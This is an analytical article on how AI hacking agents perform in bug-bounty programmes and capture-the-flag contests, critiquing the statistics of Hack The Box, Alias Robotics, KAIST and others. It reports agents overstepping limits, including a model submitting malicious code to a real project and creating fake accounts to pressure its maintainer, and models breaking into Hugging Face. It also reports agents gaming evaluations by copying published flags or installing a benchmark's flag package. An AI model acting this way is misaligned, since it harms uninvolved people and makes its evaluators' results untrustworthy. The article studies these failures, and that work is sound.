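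An agent that specialises in hard flaws avoids the race to file first, but it earns no extra HackerOne reputation points for them unless the programme pays a larger bounty. An agent that finds easy flaws can rise in the rankings by filing a few minutes earlier or, as FireCompass's account suggests, by having reviewers on duty at night. Its rank then depends on the company's staffing as well as its software.

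Results from different years are also hard to compare. Once most hunters use AI, an agent that improves at the same pace as its competitors keeps the same rank. Programmes have raised their standards, so a finding that earned points in 2025 may earn none in late 2026. Entry rules such as those of Node.js favour established accounts over a new agent, even a capable one.

Even live programmes are no longer an entirely fresh test for agents. Stenberg says that as soon as curl publishes a fix, researchers use AI to search for similar mistakes nearby. An agent that finds one has found a new bug, but a human or another AI has already shown it where to look. Public reports of minor flaws provide such clues even earlier.

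### Permission, scope and third parties

An agent may attack anything it can reach in a sealed benchmark, but on a bounty platform it needs permission under rules that each programme writes. In May 2026 the maker of pwnkit, an automated testing tool, sorted the policies of 590 HackerOne programmes by searching for terms such as "scanner" and "automated".

| Policy on automated testing | Programmes | Share |
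|---|---|---|
| Forbids it | 131 | 22% |
| Discourages or limits it | 198 | 34% |
| Does not mention it | 259 | 44% |
| Explicitly allows it with a rate limit | 2 | 0.3% |

Keyword searches misclassify some policies, and a ban on simple scanners may not be meant for an agent that tests carefully. The count still suggests that few programmes had followed Prins's mid-2025 advice to rewrite rules against automation and judge reports by their quality. An agent's results therefore reflect which companies allow it to test. XBOW lost access to one programme over a rule against automation.

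An agent must also work out which systems it is allowed to test. The maker of pwnkit found 23 paying programmes whose machine-readable scope listed no usable targets, because the real list was in the written policy. An agent that relied on the machine-readable scope would skip those programmes, and one that guessed from the policy text might attack an out-of-scope system. According to pwnkit's maker, HackerOne's May 2026 penalties for AI misuse cover excessive traffic and reports on out-of-scope systems, and escalate from a final warning to a year's suspension and then a permanent ban.

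FireCompass enforced such limits with separate software rather than relying on the model to respect them. The software blocked any host outside the scope, capped the request rate and, by default, prevented the agent from changing or deleting data. The company says these controls reduced the number of findings. An agent with such controls would score lower on a benchmark that counts only solved tasks.

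Even a permitted test can affect people who never agreed to it. FireCompass's agent found a service that returned another customer's personal data when the agent changed the company number in a request. Reading one record may be enough to prove such a flaw, but that record still contains a real person's data.

The danger is greater when an agent attacks someone outside the test. In July 2026, during an AISI test with internet access, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, as AISI reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). AISI says no harm resulted. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

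According to PentesterLab (2026), the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face that month had no permission either, and the intrusion involved roughly 17,600 actions. In both cases the agent was supposed to be taking a test, so a developer that enters an agent in a live programme needs controls that work even when the agent ignores the programme's scope.

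## Hack The Box's comparisons of AI-assisted and human-only teams

HackerOne's list of individual hunters mixes people who use AI with people who don't. Hack The Box tried to separate the two groups in November 2025 by running its NeuroGrid contest in two editions with the same challenges, one for people and one for AI agents. It calculated that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams, although the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. Teams chose their own edition, so the ratio reflects both the effect of AI and differences between the people who entered.

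### How NeuroGrid worked

Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, published in March 2026, compares teams that had 72 hours to attempt challenges in nine domains at four levels of difficulty. Of the 1,337 human-only teams and 156 AI teams that registered, Hack The Box analysed the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge. It calls these teams active, though many solved nothing. A team could be one person. In *Neurogrid CTF*, diemoeve reports entering the human-only edition alone and finishing in the top four.

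Agents connected to NeuroGrid through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a language model to call outside programs. They used the connection to start the server for a challenge and to submit flags, so nobody had to copy anything between the agent and the scoreboard. Hack The Box had tested its MCP connection in an internal contest before releasing it in June 2025, according to b3rt0ll0 and pzyc0 (2025).

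Hack The Box says that people oversaw the AI teams but does not say how much they could help. In *Neurogrid CTF*, the entrant 0ca (2025) describes the event as AI-only and the human role as supervision, which involved launching agents, watching for when they stopped, and encouraging them to try something else. 0ca finished fifth among the AI teams with 38 of the 45 flags (some challenges had more than one).

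0ca's account also shows how much the result depended on money and choice of tools. A free model, Grok 4.1 Fast, solved eight challenges. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved ten more in the same harness. 0ca solved another five by working interactively with Sonnet 4.5 in the code editor Cursor, and Claude Code added three, one of them only in part. On the last day, 0ca tried OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex, which solved four more, including two rated Hard. 0ca had held back because of the cost and had not expected language models to solve Hard challenges. The "AI teams" in the data therefore include agents left largely alone, people working closely with an agent, and entrants who did both within one weekend.

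### What the figures count

Of the teams that attempted a challenge, 73% of AI teams and 46% of human-only teams solved at least one. The successful AI teams solved an average of 27% of the challenges (about ten), compared with 16% (about six) for the successful human-only teams. Hack The Box's claim that AI teams had a 70% higher solve rate comes from these two averages.

If the teams that solved nothing count as zeros, the averages fall to about 20% and 7%, a ratio of 2.7. Hack The Box's figure of 3.2 is higher because it calculates a ratio for each challenge and then averages the ratios. For example, if 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams solve an easy challenge, while 4% and 0.5% solve a hard one, the ratios are 2 and 8, which average 5, even though the AI teams have solved only 2.1 times as many challenges per team. Hack The Box chose this method to stop popular challenges from dominating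 the result, but it means that a few solves of a hard challenge can move the average. If 10 of the 958 human teams and 4 of the 120 AI teams solved a challenge, its ratio would be 3.2, and a fifth AI team would raise it to 4.0.

Hack The Box also compared the best teams in each group.

| Teams compared | Solve rate, AI ÷ human | Speed, AI ÷ human |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | 1.4–1.7 |
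| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

If the last row takes 5% of each group, it compares about 6 AI teams with 48 human ones.

The speed figures compare the median times of the teams that solved each challenge. Hack The Box does not say when the clock started. If it started with the event, agents could look faster just by working in parallel. A person who solves six one-hour challenges in turn finishes the first after one hour and the last after six, with a median of 3.5 hours. Six agents that each solve one of those challenges at the same speed would all finish after one hour and appear 3.5 times as fast.

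The overall speed figure also seems to have changed. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported in March 2026, from the same study, that AI teams were slightly slower on average across all solving teams. In the current version of Hack The Box's report, they are 43% faster. A switch from averages to medians could explain this, since a few very late solves raise an average much more than a median. Both accounts show a large advantage among the top teams. A press release from Hack The Box (2026) described that advantage as "up to 4.1x more output", which can't be right for teams that had only 1.69 times the solve rate.

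### Where the agents fell short

The AI advantage was 2.40 on Very Easy challenges, peaked at 3.89 on Medium and fell to 2.97 on Hard. 0ca identifies the three challenges that no AI team solved as two binary-exploitation puzzles and one about blockchain, and notes that the top human team solved all three. 0ca attributes the AI teams' failures on the exploitation puzzles more to the tools than to the models, because a debugger prints long output that fills the context window.

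Hack The Box interprets the pattern as a "creativity moat", meaning that people keep their lead in tasks that need improvisation. Its main examples are coding and reverse engineering, where the AI advantage was only about twofold. The evidence is thin. The smallest advantage, 1.68, was in forensics, which Hack The Box does not count among the creative domains. 0ca's free model also solved four coding challenges, one at each difficulty level up to Hard, so the AI advantage in coding may be small because many human entrants can program, rather than because AI is bad at it.

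These limits date from November 2025, and the models used are now about a year old. They reflect what about a hundred entrants achieved that week with the tools and budgets they had.

### Why the advantage shrinks towards the top

The higher the human teams' solve rate, the smaller the ratio by which AI teams can exceed it. If a group of strong human teams solves 60% of the challenges, a group of AI teams that solved every one would have only 1.67 times its solve rate. For individual teams, the same agent can likewise produce a larger proportional gain for a weak team than for a strong one. Suppose an agent can solve the same 15 challenges for anyone who runs it. A novice who would have solved three of them alone now solves 15, five times as many. An expert who would have solved 20 challenges alone, including 12 of the agent's 15, now solves 23, a gain of 15%.

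Self-selection would produce the same pattern even if AI helped nobody. Anyone could register for the human-only edition and try a puzzle, but an AI team had to set up an agent, connect it through MCP and usually pay for a model, which probably discouraged casual entrants. More than half of the human-only teams that attempted a challenge solved nothing, compared with just over a quarter of the AI teams. A comparison of whole groups would therefore favour AI, and the difference would shrink among the top teams, which include few casual entrants in either edition.

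The published figures allow a rough test of this explanation. Leaving out the teams that solved nothing reduces the ratio of average solve rates from 2.7 to 1.7, so those teams account for a large part of the gap. Some of the human teams left out might have solved a challenge with an agent's help, so 1.7 may understate the benefit of AI. It may also overstate the benefit, because the remaining AI teams could still have been more skilled or more committed. The data can't separate these possibilities, though self-selection alone is unlikely to explain a speed advantage that grows towards the top of the field.

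Among the best players, selection may instead have favoured the human-only edition. Experts who enjoy solving puzzles by hand had a good reason to enter it, and it produced the only perfect score. The same experts might have beaten both groups if they had worked with agents, but the comparison includes no such teams.

Hack The Box treats the figure for all teams as representing early-career staff, the figure for the top 25% as mid-career staff and the figure for the top 5% as the elite, and it recommends a different staffing policy for each group. But it gives no data on the entrants' jobs or experience, and the figure for all teams also includes the elite teams. Hack The Box sells security training to employers, so it benefits from the conclusion that companies need both AI and better-trained people.

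### Whether the comparison was controlled

Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid the largest "controlled comparison" of its kind, but the press release's phrase, "side-by-side benchmark", is more accurate. Hack The Box controlled the challenges and the time available, which is more than most comparisons of people and AI do, but not who used AI, team size, how much teams spent or how closely they supervised their agents. Its report also describes no check that human-only teams worked without AI.

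In a controlled test of AI's benefit, researchers would recruit teams, measure their skill on earlier challenges and randomly assign agents to half of them. More cheaply, they could ask the same teams to solve one set of challenges with agents and a matched set without them. Hack The Box could also have compared AI and human-only teams with similar records on its platform, which would have removed some of the difference in skill.

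More human involvement can lower a team's score, which complicates the company's view that agents are most valuable under expert direction. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that teams often failed to solve more challenges because players wrote poor prompts and left out context, rather than because of limits in the model's reasoning. Autonomous agents that wrote their own prompts came second overall in the contest it examined.

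### The 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark

Hack The Box's next large contest for companies, the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, let people and agents play in the same teams. It ran from 15 to 20 May 2026, with up to 30 people per team. Under Hack The Box's published rules, players could use AI to summarise files, write scripts and suggest ideas, but not to solve challenges autonomously or semi-autonomously. Teams in line for prizes might have to explain their solutions in an interview.

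Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* counts 93 agents with their own accounts across 54 teams, of which 46 were active. The agents made up 2.7% of registered accounts, submitted 4.2% of the flags and earned 4.6% of the points. Agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams but only 16 of the next 75, and the other 21 teams with agents finished outside the top 100.

The company acknowledges that this association doesn't prove that agents made teams stronger. Skilled teams may adopt new tools earlier, and Pogorelec (2026) observes in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that the people who brought AI help were those who needed it least. Large teams also have more specialists and more accounts, so they are more likely both to do well and to include someone who registers an agent.

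Agent accounts submitted 4.2% of the flags, but this probably understates AI's contribution. A player could get an answer from an agent and submit it from a personal account, and the rules gave teams a reason to do so.

Results had also changed over three years:

| Year | Teams that solved every challenge | Median time of a solve, from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | 26.1 hours |
| 2025 | 3 | 16.3 hours |
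| 2026 | 15 | 13.8 hours |

Hack The Box warns that the number and mix of challenges changed between years, as did the entrants, their preparation and their tools. A smaller or easier set of challenges would by itself produce more full clears. About 80% of the fall in median time came between 2024 and 2025, but nearly all of the rise in full clears came between 2025 and 2026. If better agents were the main cause of both changes, the two should have happened closer together.

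Hack The Box still describes AI as a leading cause of the faster solves and cites NeuroGrid in support. But NeuroGrid also has a selection problem, so its results don't confirm those of the first contest. The results of both contests are compatible with a real benefit from AI but don't show how large it is.

### Alias Robotics and the "solved game"

Alias Robotics, whose agent CAI won the AI edition of NeuroGrid, drew a bolder conclusion in a December 2025 paper. Citing five contests from 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that Jeopardy-style CTFs have become "a solved game" for well-engineered agents. The company sells subscriptions to CAI and to its own language model, alias1. The paper also advertises a 98% cut in running costs, a figure that treats alias1 as free because subscribers can use it without limit.

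Several of the ranks in the paper come from partway through a contest.

| Contest | Rank during the contest | Final rank | Outside record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 6th after 3 hours | 21st | 20th |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 22nd after 3 hours | 859th | 859th |
| Dragos | 1st in hours 7–8 | 6th | Not in the published top five |
| Pointer Overflow | 14th | 21st | Another team 33rd with fewer points |
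| NeuroGrid | 1st from hour 6 | 1st, AI teams only | Best AI team 32 of 36, best human team 36 |

The company attributes its lower final ranks to planned pauses. That is reasonable for the two March contests, where CAI stopped after three hours. It is less convincing for Dragos, a 48-hour contest on the security of industrial machinery that began on 29 October 2025. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAI had solved 32 of 34 challenges by hour 20 and stopped at hour 24. No team solved one of the remaining two challenges. Only the three leading teams solved the other, which CAI had already failed to solve even with human help. More time would have helped only if CAI had eventually solved that second challenge.

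Dragos' *Another Record-Breaking Year* lists five human teams at the top, which is consistent with sixth place for CAI. It counts 33 challenges instead of 34 and says that three teams solved them all, so it probably leaves out the one that nobody solved. The fourth and fifth teams finished with 18,900 points, the same as CAI's score before deductions for hints. CAI took every hint, and Dragos deducted one point for each hint on harder challenges. Those few points may have kept CAI out of fourth place, but they can't explain the gap of about 1,000 points to the leaders.

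Alias Robotics also claims that CAI was 37% faster than elite human teams at Dragos. This figure compares CAI's speed in reaching 10,000 points with the average speed of the five leading teams. One of them, hxteam, took more than 20 hours to get there and still finished second. Without hxteam, CAI's advantage falls to 18%. CAI was only 3% faster than the quickest human team. The result also depends on the threshold, since four of the five teams reached 5,000 points before CAI did, while CAI was the first to reach 15,000.

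CAI was not fully autonomous at Dragos. People fetched the challenges, submitted the flags and gave minimal hints, and the operators occasionally supplemented alias1 with other companies' models. In one 400-point challenge, the organisers supplied a program with a warning not to run it. CAI searched the file for readable text containing the word "flag" and found the answer. The solve took 6 minutes 38 seconds, including the wait for a person to submit the answer. The solution was sensible, but it shows that some of the points required little skill.

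The Pointer Overflow comparison is weaker still. CAI joined this nine-week contest on 4 November, near the end, and collected 11,500 points in 24 hours of operation spread over 60 hours. Alias Robotics projects that it would have reached the maximum of 16,000 in about 80 hours, compared with 31 to 54 days for the leading human teams. But according to CTFtime's *Pointer Overflow CTF*, the organisers released ten challenges a week for eight weeks, so nobody could have finished within 80 hours of the start. The projection also assumes that CAI would have solved the remaining 27% of the challenges, presumably the harder ones, at the same pace. The contest was aimed at beginners and offered a first prize of $200. CAI's final rank is plausible, since CTFtime lists another team in 33rd place with 8,700 points.

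CAI's clearest success was at NeuroGrid, where it captured 41 of 45 flags and beat every other AI team. Alias Robotics describes the prize as $50,000, whereas 0ca says the top three teams shared $50,000 in AI credits. The win doesn't show how CAI would have ranked among the people in the other edition, where at least one team captured more flags.

The paper also claims that CAI was 20 times as fast as human teams at NeuroGrid, because it took 64 minutes to reach a score that took them more than 24 hours. Elsewhere, the paper identifies the competitor that needed more than 24 hours as 0ca, an AI entrant that had started with a free model to save money. The 20-fold difference is therefore between two AI systems with different budgets, and it provides no evidence about people.

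CAI's results show that by late 2025 a good agent could solve most of the challenges in some professional contests, often very quickly. But CAI left more than a quarter of Pointer Overflow unsolved, and NeuroGrid had three challenges that no AI team solved. Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, list the Dragos result as sixth place and concede that CAI had matched or exceeded human speed but not human strategic reasoning.

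## Studies that gave agents unpublished challenges

In the summer of 2025, researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, measured how much worse agents do on new challenges than on old ones. CAI's results can't be used to measure this because the contests it entered differed in difficulty, format and field. The researchers ran the same agents on an old benchmark and in five live contests. On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the new ones, according to *CTFusion*. The researchers suspect that contamination inflated the higher figure, but they can't tell from their data how much of the gap came from contamination and how much from harder challenges.

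### How CTFusion enters a contest in progress

A contest gives each team one account, which makes it awkward to test several agents. Separate accounts for the agents would add teams to the scoreboard and push human teams down the rankings. If the agents shared one account, each would see which challenges the others had solved and could no longer attempt them from scratch. CTFusion solves both problems with a proxy, a program that sits between the agents and the contest's website.

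1. A control panel assigns a challenge to an agent, which runs in its own container under a fixed resource limit.
2. The agent reads the challenge and fetches its files through an MCP server, the kind of connection Hack The Box used for NeuroGrid.
3. When the agent thinks it has the flag, it submits the flag to the proxy.
4. If no agent has solved the challenge before, the proxy forwards the correct flag to the organisers, whose scoreboard credits the shared account.
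5. If another agent has already solved it, the proxy checks the flag itself and sends nothing to the organisers.
6. The proxy gives the result only to the agent that submitted the flag. The others still see the challenge as unsolved.

The organisers therefore see a single team that solves each challenge at most once. The team gets credit for every challenge that any of its agents solves, so it can rank higher than any one agent would alone. This made little difference in the study because the agents were weak, but a group of strong agents could win a prize.

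CTFusion works with CTFd, free software for hosting contests. The KAIST researchers found that at least 45 of the 192 online contests CTFtime recorded between January and August 2025 used CTFd, so the method could supply new challenges for most of the year.

### Half the score on live challenges

The researchers chose five contests from July and August 2025: CubeCTF, UIUCTF, WWCTF, SekaiCTF and scriptCTF. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two harnesses, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, the second of which splits the work between a planner and an executor. Each combination of model and harness had three attempts at each challenge, with a limit of about $3 per attempt. For comparison, the six combinations also attempted 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, drawn from contests held between 2017 and 2023.

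| Model | Harness | Live contests, pass@3 | NYU CTF Bench, pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 9.66% | 19.44% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 5.11% | 14.44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 6.82% | 17.22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 5.68% | 12.78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 5.11% | 12.22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 5.11% | 10.56% |

*CTFusion* doesn't give the total number of live challenges, but its percentages are consistent with 176. The appendix lists 139 for four of the contests, which would leave 37 for scriptCTF. On that count, the best combination solved 17 live challenges, or 9.66%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 15%. The same combination solved 35 challenges on the old benchmark, which gives an interval of about 14% to 26%. The two intervals barely overlap, and all six combinations did worse on the live challenges, so the gap is unlikely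 to be due to luck.

The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, which the researchers take as a sign that old benchmarks can still rank models even when they inflate the scores. This is weak evidence, because two unrelated rankings of three models would match one time in six, and GPT-4.1 solved only eight more live challenges than Claude 3.5 Sonnet across both harnesses.

Results from single contests were much less stable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet in D-CIPHER tied for weakest of the six combinations overall, but it had the best rank of the six at CubeCTF, where it would have come 90th among the 375 active teams. It would have come 535th of 642 at UIUCTF and earned no rank at SekaiCTF.

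The $3 limit also held the scores down. On the old benchmark, 45% of failed attempts ended because the agent had used up its budget. Another 30% ended when the agent got stuck in a program that never finished, such as a text editor it could not exit.

All three models are long out of date. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 solved 9 of 30 web challenges and GPT-5 solved 19, using the same simple harness. In 2026, agents solved every challenge in some open contests. No later study appears to have repeated the KAIST comparison with current models, so the measured gap applies to agents of mid-2025. The gap may be larger, or almost zero, for a model that now solves nearly every old challenge.

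### Harder challenges or remembered ones

The live challenges may simply have been harder. To check, the KAIST researchers compared the weights that CTFtime uses to convert contest results into rating points. CTFtime bases each weight on who takes part, how they place and how the community votes. The mean weight was 39.64 for the live contests and 31.64 for those behind the old benchmark, which the researchers call broadly comparable. By that measure, though, the live contests were a quarter harder. Their weights also varied widely, with three of the five at about 25 and UIUCTF at 69.35. A contest's prestige is also a poor guide to the difficulty of its typical challenge, because even famous contests include easy ones for beginners. The share of human teams that solved each challenge would have been a better measure.

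Contamination is also plausible, because players had published solutions to many of the old challenges before the models' training data ended (June 2024 for GPT-4.1 and April 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The researchers tested for it by telling D-CIPHER not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment". GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash together solved 49 of 360 challenges without this instruction and 35 with it.

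The researchers conclude that a significant part of D-CIPHER's success probably came from remembered solutions. But if the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. The instruction is also ambiguous, because a model could take it as a ban on general security knowledge, which it needs for any challenge. A model also may not be able to tell whether an idea comes from a remembered solution.

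In September 2026, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues tested flag recall more directly in *Reveree*, using nine Claude and GPT-5 models and 88 reverse-engineering challenges. They gave each model only a challenge's description, with no files or tools, and asked for the flag. The models reproduced flags from picoCTF, the student contest, but recalled almost none from NYU CTF Bench, the benchmark KAIST used. When the researchers renamed or paraphrased challenges the models had solved, the models still solved most of them. Remembered flags therefore probably explain little of the KAIST gap, although the study covered newer models and only one category of challenge. It also can't rule out that a model remembers how to solve a challenge but not the flag itself.

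In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) at Imperial College London and AISI rewrote 16 Python challenges from Cybench and InterCode-CTF, producing 24 versions of each with the same underlying solution. The 13 model configurations they tested performed well when variables were renamed. Adding useless loops, conditions or functions, one kind at a time, left the success rate between 88% and 95%. Combining all of these with misleading comments lowered it to 64%, and using a program that scrambles code lowered it to 28%.

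An agent that depended on recognising a familiar text should have failed once the names changed, so this result also counts against simple memorisation. The drop on scrambled code isn't evidence of memorisation, because unscrambling code is extra work for anyone. The researchers had also picked challenges that strong models already solved reliably, and most of these challenges needed only a small change to a script. A remembered method would still work on the rewritten versions, so this test, like the test of flag recall, doesn't rule out that agents remembered the method.

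### When agents look up the answer

The KAIST researchers found clearer evidence of solution lookup. In their experiment, web search raised the D-CIPHER agent's total from 68 solves to 130 across three models and the 180 old challenges, or from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 cases of what *CTFusion* calls cheating. In 63 the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in 8 it followed a published solution. If each case produced a separate solve, the agent got only 59 solves without cheating, fewer than the 68 it got without web access.

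In one run, the agent read the benchmark's documentation and installed its Python package, which contained every flag in the benchmark. The agent then used the package to print the flag it needed.

The agent's instructions made such behaviour more likely. They required every plan to start with a web search, and the example plan for one category included researching "techniques and solutions". The researchers defend this by arguing that human players also begin by searching. But the 71 cases don't show how often an agent would look up a solution without these instructions.

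In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company dreadnode tested 22 models for cheating, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 23 medium-difficulty challenges from Cybench. The agents had web tools but no instructions to use them. The researchers then repeated the test with a simple ban on cheating, and again with a stricter ban that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

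| Instruction | Challenges passed | Passed without cheating | Passed with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 132 | 78 |
| Plain ban (21 models) | 204 | 174 | 30 |
| Strict ban | 185 | 174 | 11 |

When cheating was not banned, 21 of the 22 models cheated or tried to, and the other solved no challenges. Earlier audits of Cybench found cheating in only 0.3% to 3.4% of the runs they examined. Kouremetis and colleagues looked for more kinds of cheating, including searching the agent's own machine for the flag. Other testers may already have forbidden some kinds of cheating.

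They also report that cheating inflated scores by up to five times, but this figure overstates the problem. It comes from GPT-5.4, which passed ten challenges without a ban, but only two of them cleanly. Under the strict ban it passed seven cleanly, so it had often looked up answers to challenges it could solve. Across all the models, the raw pass rate was 41.5%, and the clean rate was 26.1% without a ban but 34.4% with the strict one. That 34.4% is probably the best estimate of what the models could do unaided. The method also counts a pass as cheating if the agent looked for an answer at any point, even if it then found the flag by itself.

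A trace-by-trace audit found that agents looked up answers far less often. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* examined 1,056 flags that six models from 2026 recovered on four old benchmarks. About 73% followed an attack visible in the record, and human reviewers confirmed that the models had worked out another 11% by reasoning. The other 16% lacked adequate support. In 151 of those cases, the flag was exposed somewhere the agent could read it, and only 17 involved memory or an outside source. In one of the 17, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the server it was meant to attack, so it read the solution in the organisers' public repository.

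The two studies used different tools and definitions, so their rates do not directly conflict. The audit would also miss an agent that remembered a published method and then carried out the attack, because its record would look like an honest solve.

A live contest prevents agents from finding published solutions, but new challenges can still have badly hidden flags. CAI found one at Dragos with a text search. In the audit, cases of badly hidden flags were nearly nine times as common as cases of recall and lookup combined.

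### Twelve agents in a student contest

KAIST's agents attempted live challenges, but the study compared them with people only through estimated ranks. Researchers at William & Mary, an American university, and IBM compared agents with people more closely by holding a 24-hour contest on campus with 17 new challenges, worth 7,700 points in total, and running agents on the same set. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* reports results for four harnesses with three Claude models each. One of the harnesses, a proprietary agent whose developer the researchers don't name, had been among the best in the AI edition of NeuroGrid.

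| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 12 of 17 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. Claude Code with the same model scored 4,600, which would have placed third. The second-place result was the best of twelve combinations of agent and model, selected after the results were known. Seven of the twelve solved four challenges or fewer.

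The researchers give the winning agent's cost as $96.32 in their introduction and $95.32 in their results. Their average costs by category add up to the lower figure. They also say the agent needed about four hours, a fifth of the time the people had, but their average times by category add up to nearly 15 hours for all 17 challenges. The four hours probably leave out most of the time the agent spent on the five challenges it failed. Agents can attempt challenges in parallel, so they could complete 15 hours of computing in less time.

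Each agent had up to three attempts at a challenge, with a larger budget each time. The limits for Sonnet 4.5 were $3, $5 and $10, a total of $18 per challenge, twice what KAIST allowed.

The human field was not especially strong. Of the 95 competitors, 41 agreed to take part in the research, and 17 of those had never played in a CTF before. The researchers also gave the participants a chat assistant, CTFriend, which ran the same three Claude models. Second place therefore shows that a good harness could make better use of these models than most student teams did, but it is not a comparison with people working without AI.

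Performance depended on both the model and the harness. Sonnet 4.5 solved 12 challenges in one harness and 3 in another, while Haiku 3.5 solved no more than 3 in any harness. The two better harnesses let the model run ordinary commands and install whatever it needed. The NYU and Cybench agents limited it to a fixed set of special tools, including a network tool that couldn't exchange a series of messages with a server. The harnesses in the KAIST study also came from academic research, so a general coding agent using the same models might have done better on that study's live challenges.

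### What was hard for agents and for people

Agents did best when they could read a file, write a program and run it. All 12 agents attempted the three cryptography challenges, and half of those attempts succeeded. In reverse engineering, where people had the advantage, only a sixth of the agents' attempts succeeded. More than half of the human teams failed to solve one logic puzzle that 11 of the 12 agents solved.

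The figures for the size of these differences are less reliable. The researchers report the same gap, 10.47 percentage points, for cryptography, forensics and reverse engineering. For the mixed group of remaining challenges, they report a 55.62-point lead for agents, although no agent solved more than 40% of that group.

An agent could fail for reasons unrelated to its analysis. In one reverse-engineering challenge, the program was meant to open a window and ask for a password, but it would not start because the agent's machine had no display. The agent spent the rest of its budget trying to make it run. Its developers later returned to the challenge and told the agent to study the code without running it, supplied a list of common passwords that a firewall had blocked, and suggested that it look at more of the program. The agent then found the part it had missed and recovered the flag.

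The developers tried the same approach, which they call pair hacking, on all five challenges the agent had failed. This solved two of them and raised the agent's score to 5,700, higher than any human team's. The developers are experts who knew their own agent and where it had failed, and they were making a second attempt after the contest, so the result doesn't show that such a pair would have won during the contest. But it suggests that a few minutes of expert attention can help more than another automatic attempt.

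Bouchari and colleagues traced agents' failures more systematically. They chose 30 web challenges from XBOW's 2024 set. XBOW has not released official solutions to these, so ready-made answers were harder to find, although the challenges were not new. The researchers solved all 30 by hand to see where each agent's run went wrong. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 solved 19. Three purpose-built harnesses with GPT-5 also solved 19 each, counting a challenge as solved if any of three runs succeeded.

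In the most elaborate of these harnesses, a planner first examined the site and named the likely flaw. It was right for 23 of the 30 challenges, and the rest of the system exploited 19 of those. Three of the four failed exploits involved cross-site scripting, which the agent could not complete because it had no browser, a problem that is easy to fix. The seven flaws that the planner missed, which Claude Code also failed to recognise, were the larger problem because a tool can't help with a flaw that the agent never suspects.

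The agents had particular difficulty recognising flaws in business logic, such as a shop that lets a customer skip the payment step, because they mostly searched for familiar technical mistakes. They also missed a race condition, a flaw that appears only when two requests arrive at nearly the same moment. The purpose-built harnesses could send only one request at a time, while Claude Code could have worked in parallel but did not identify the need to. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) lists unusual program logic, race conditions and new mathematical cryptography among the tasks that still resisted agents in live contests in mid-2026.

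Bouchari and colleagues present their 63% score as a check on claims of near-human performance, including XBOW's. XBOW had reported 85% on its full set, but the two scores are not directly comparable. The researchers chose challenges to cover many kinds of flaw, and a third of their sample was easy, compared with 43% of the full set. They also stopped each run after 50 steps.

The harness with a planner and the single-agent harness both had a best score of 19 challenges, but the one with a planner was more reliable. It solved 16 challenges in all three runs, compared with 12 for the single agent. In an average run, it would solve about 17.7 challenges and the single agent 15, a difference that would matter in a real contest where an entrant had time for only one run.

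### What people did with their assistants

The contest at William & Mary also shows why people with the same models often did worse than an agent. The researchers studied 2,299 chat messages from 38 participants. Before the event, 80% of those surveyed expected to work by trial and error with the AI, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with a request such as "solve this".

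Participants had also said they would want to understand a command before running it. During the contest, they took a median of 23 seconds to reply to the assistant's suggestion with the output, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the suggested commands. The challenge writer, who reviewed some of the logs, thought that players had ended up doing little more than relaying commands and output between the AI and the computer; an autonomous agent does this faster.

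Some of the weakest players repeatedly submitted the same challenge, hoping for a better answer. This worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' tasks in general. Stronger players told the assistant what they had noticed, such as a suspicious delay in a server's replies, and included the relevant output and error messages. Participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of their tasks.

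*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* concludes that skill with AI can partly replace knowledge of security. Among participants with little CTF knowledge but much AI experience, 64% reached medium or high scores, whereas 85% of those who lacked both solved at most one challenge. But the researchers measured AI experience by how many security challenges people said they had already solved with AI. That also measures practice at solving security challenges, so the data can't show whether skill with AI or this practice helped.

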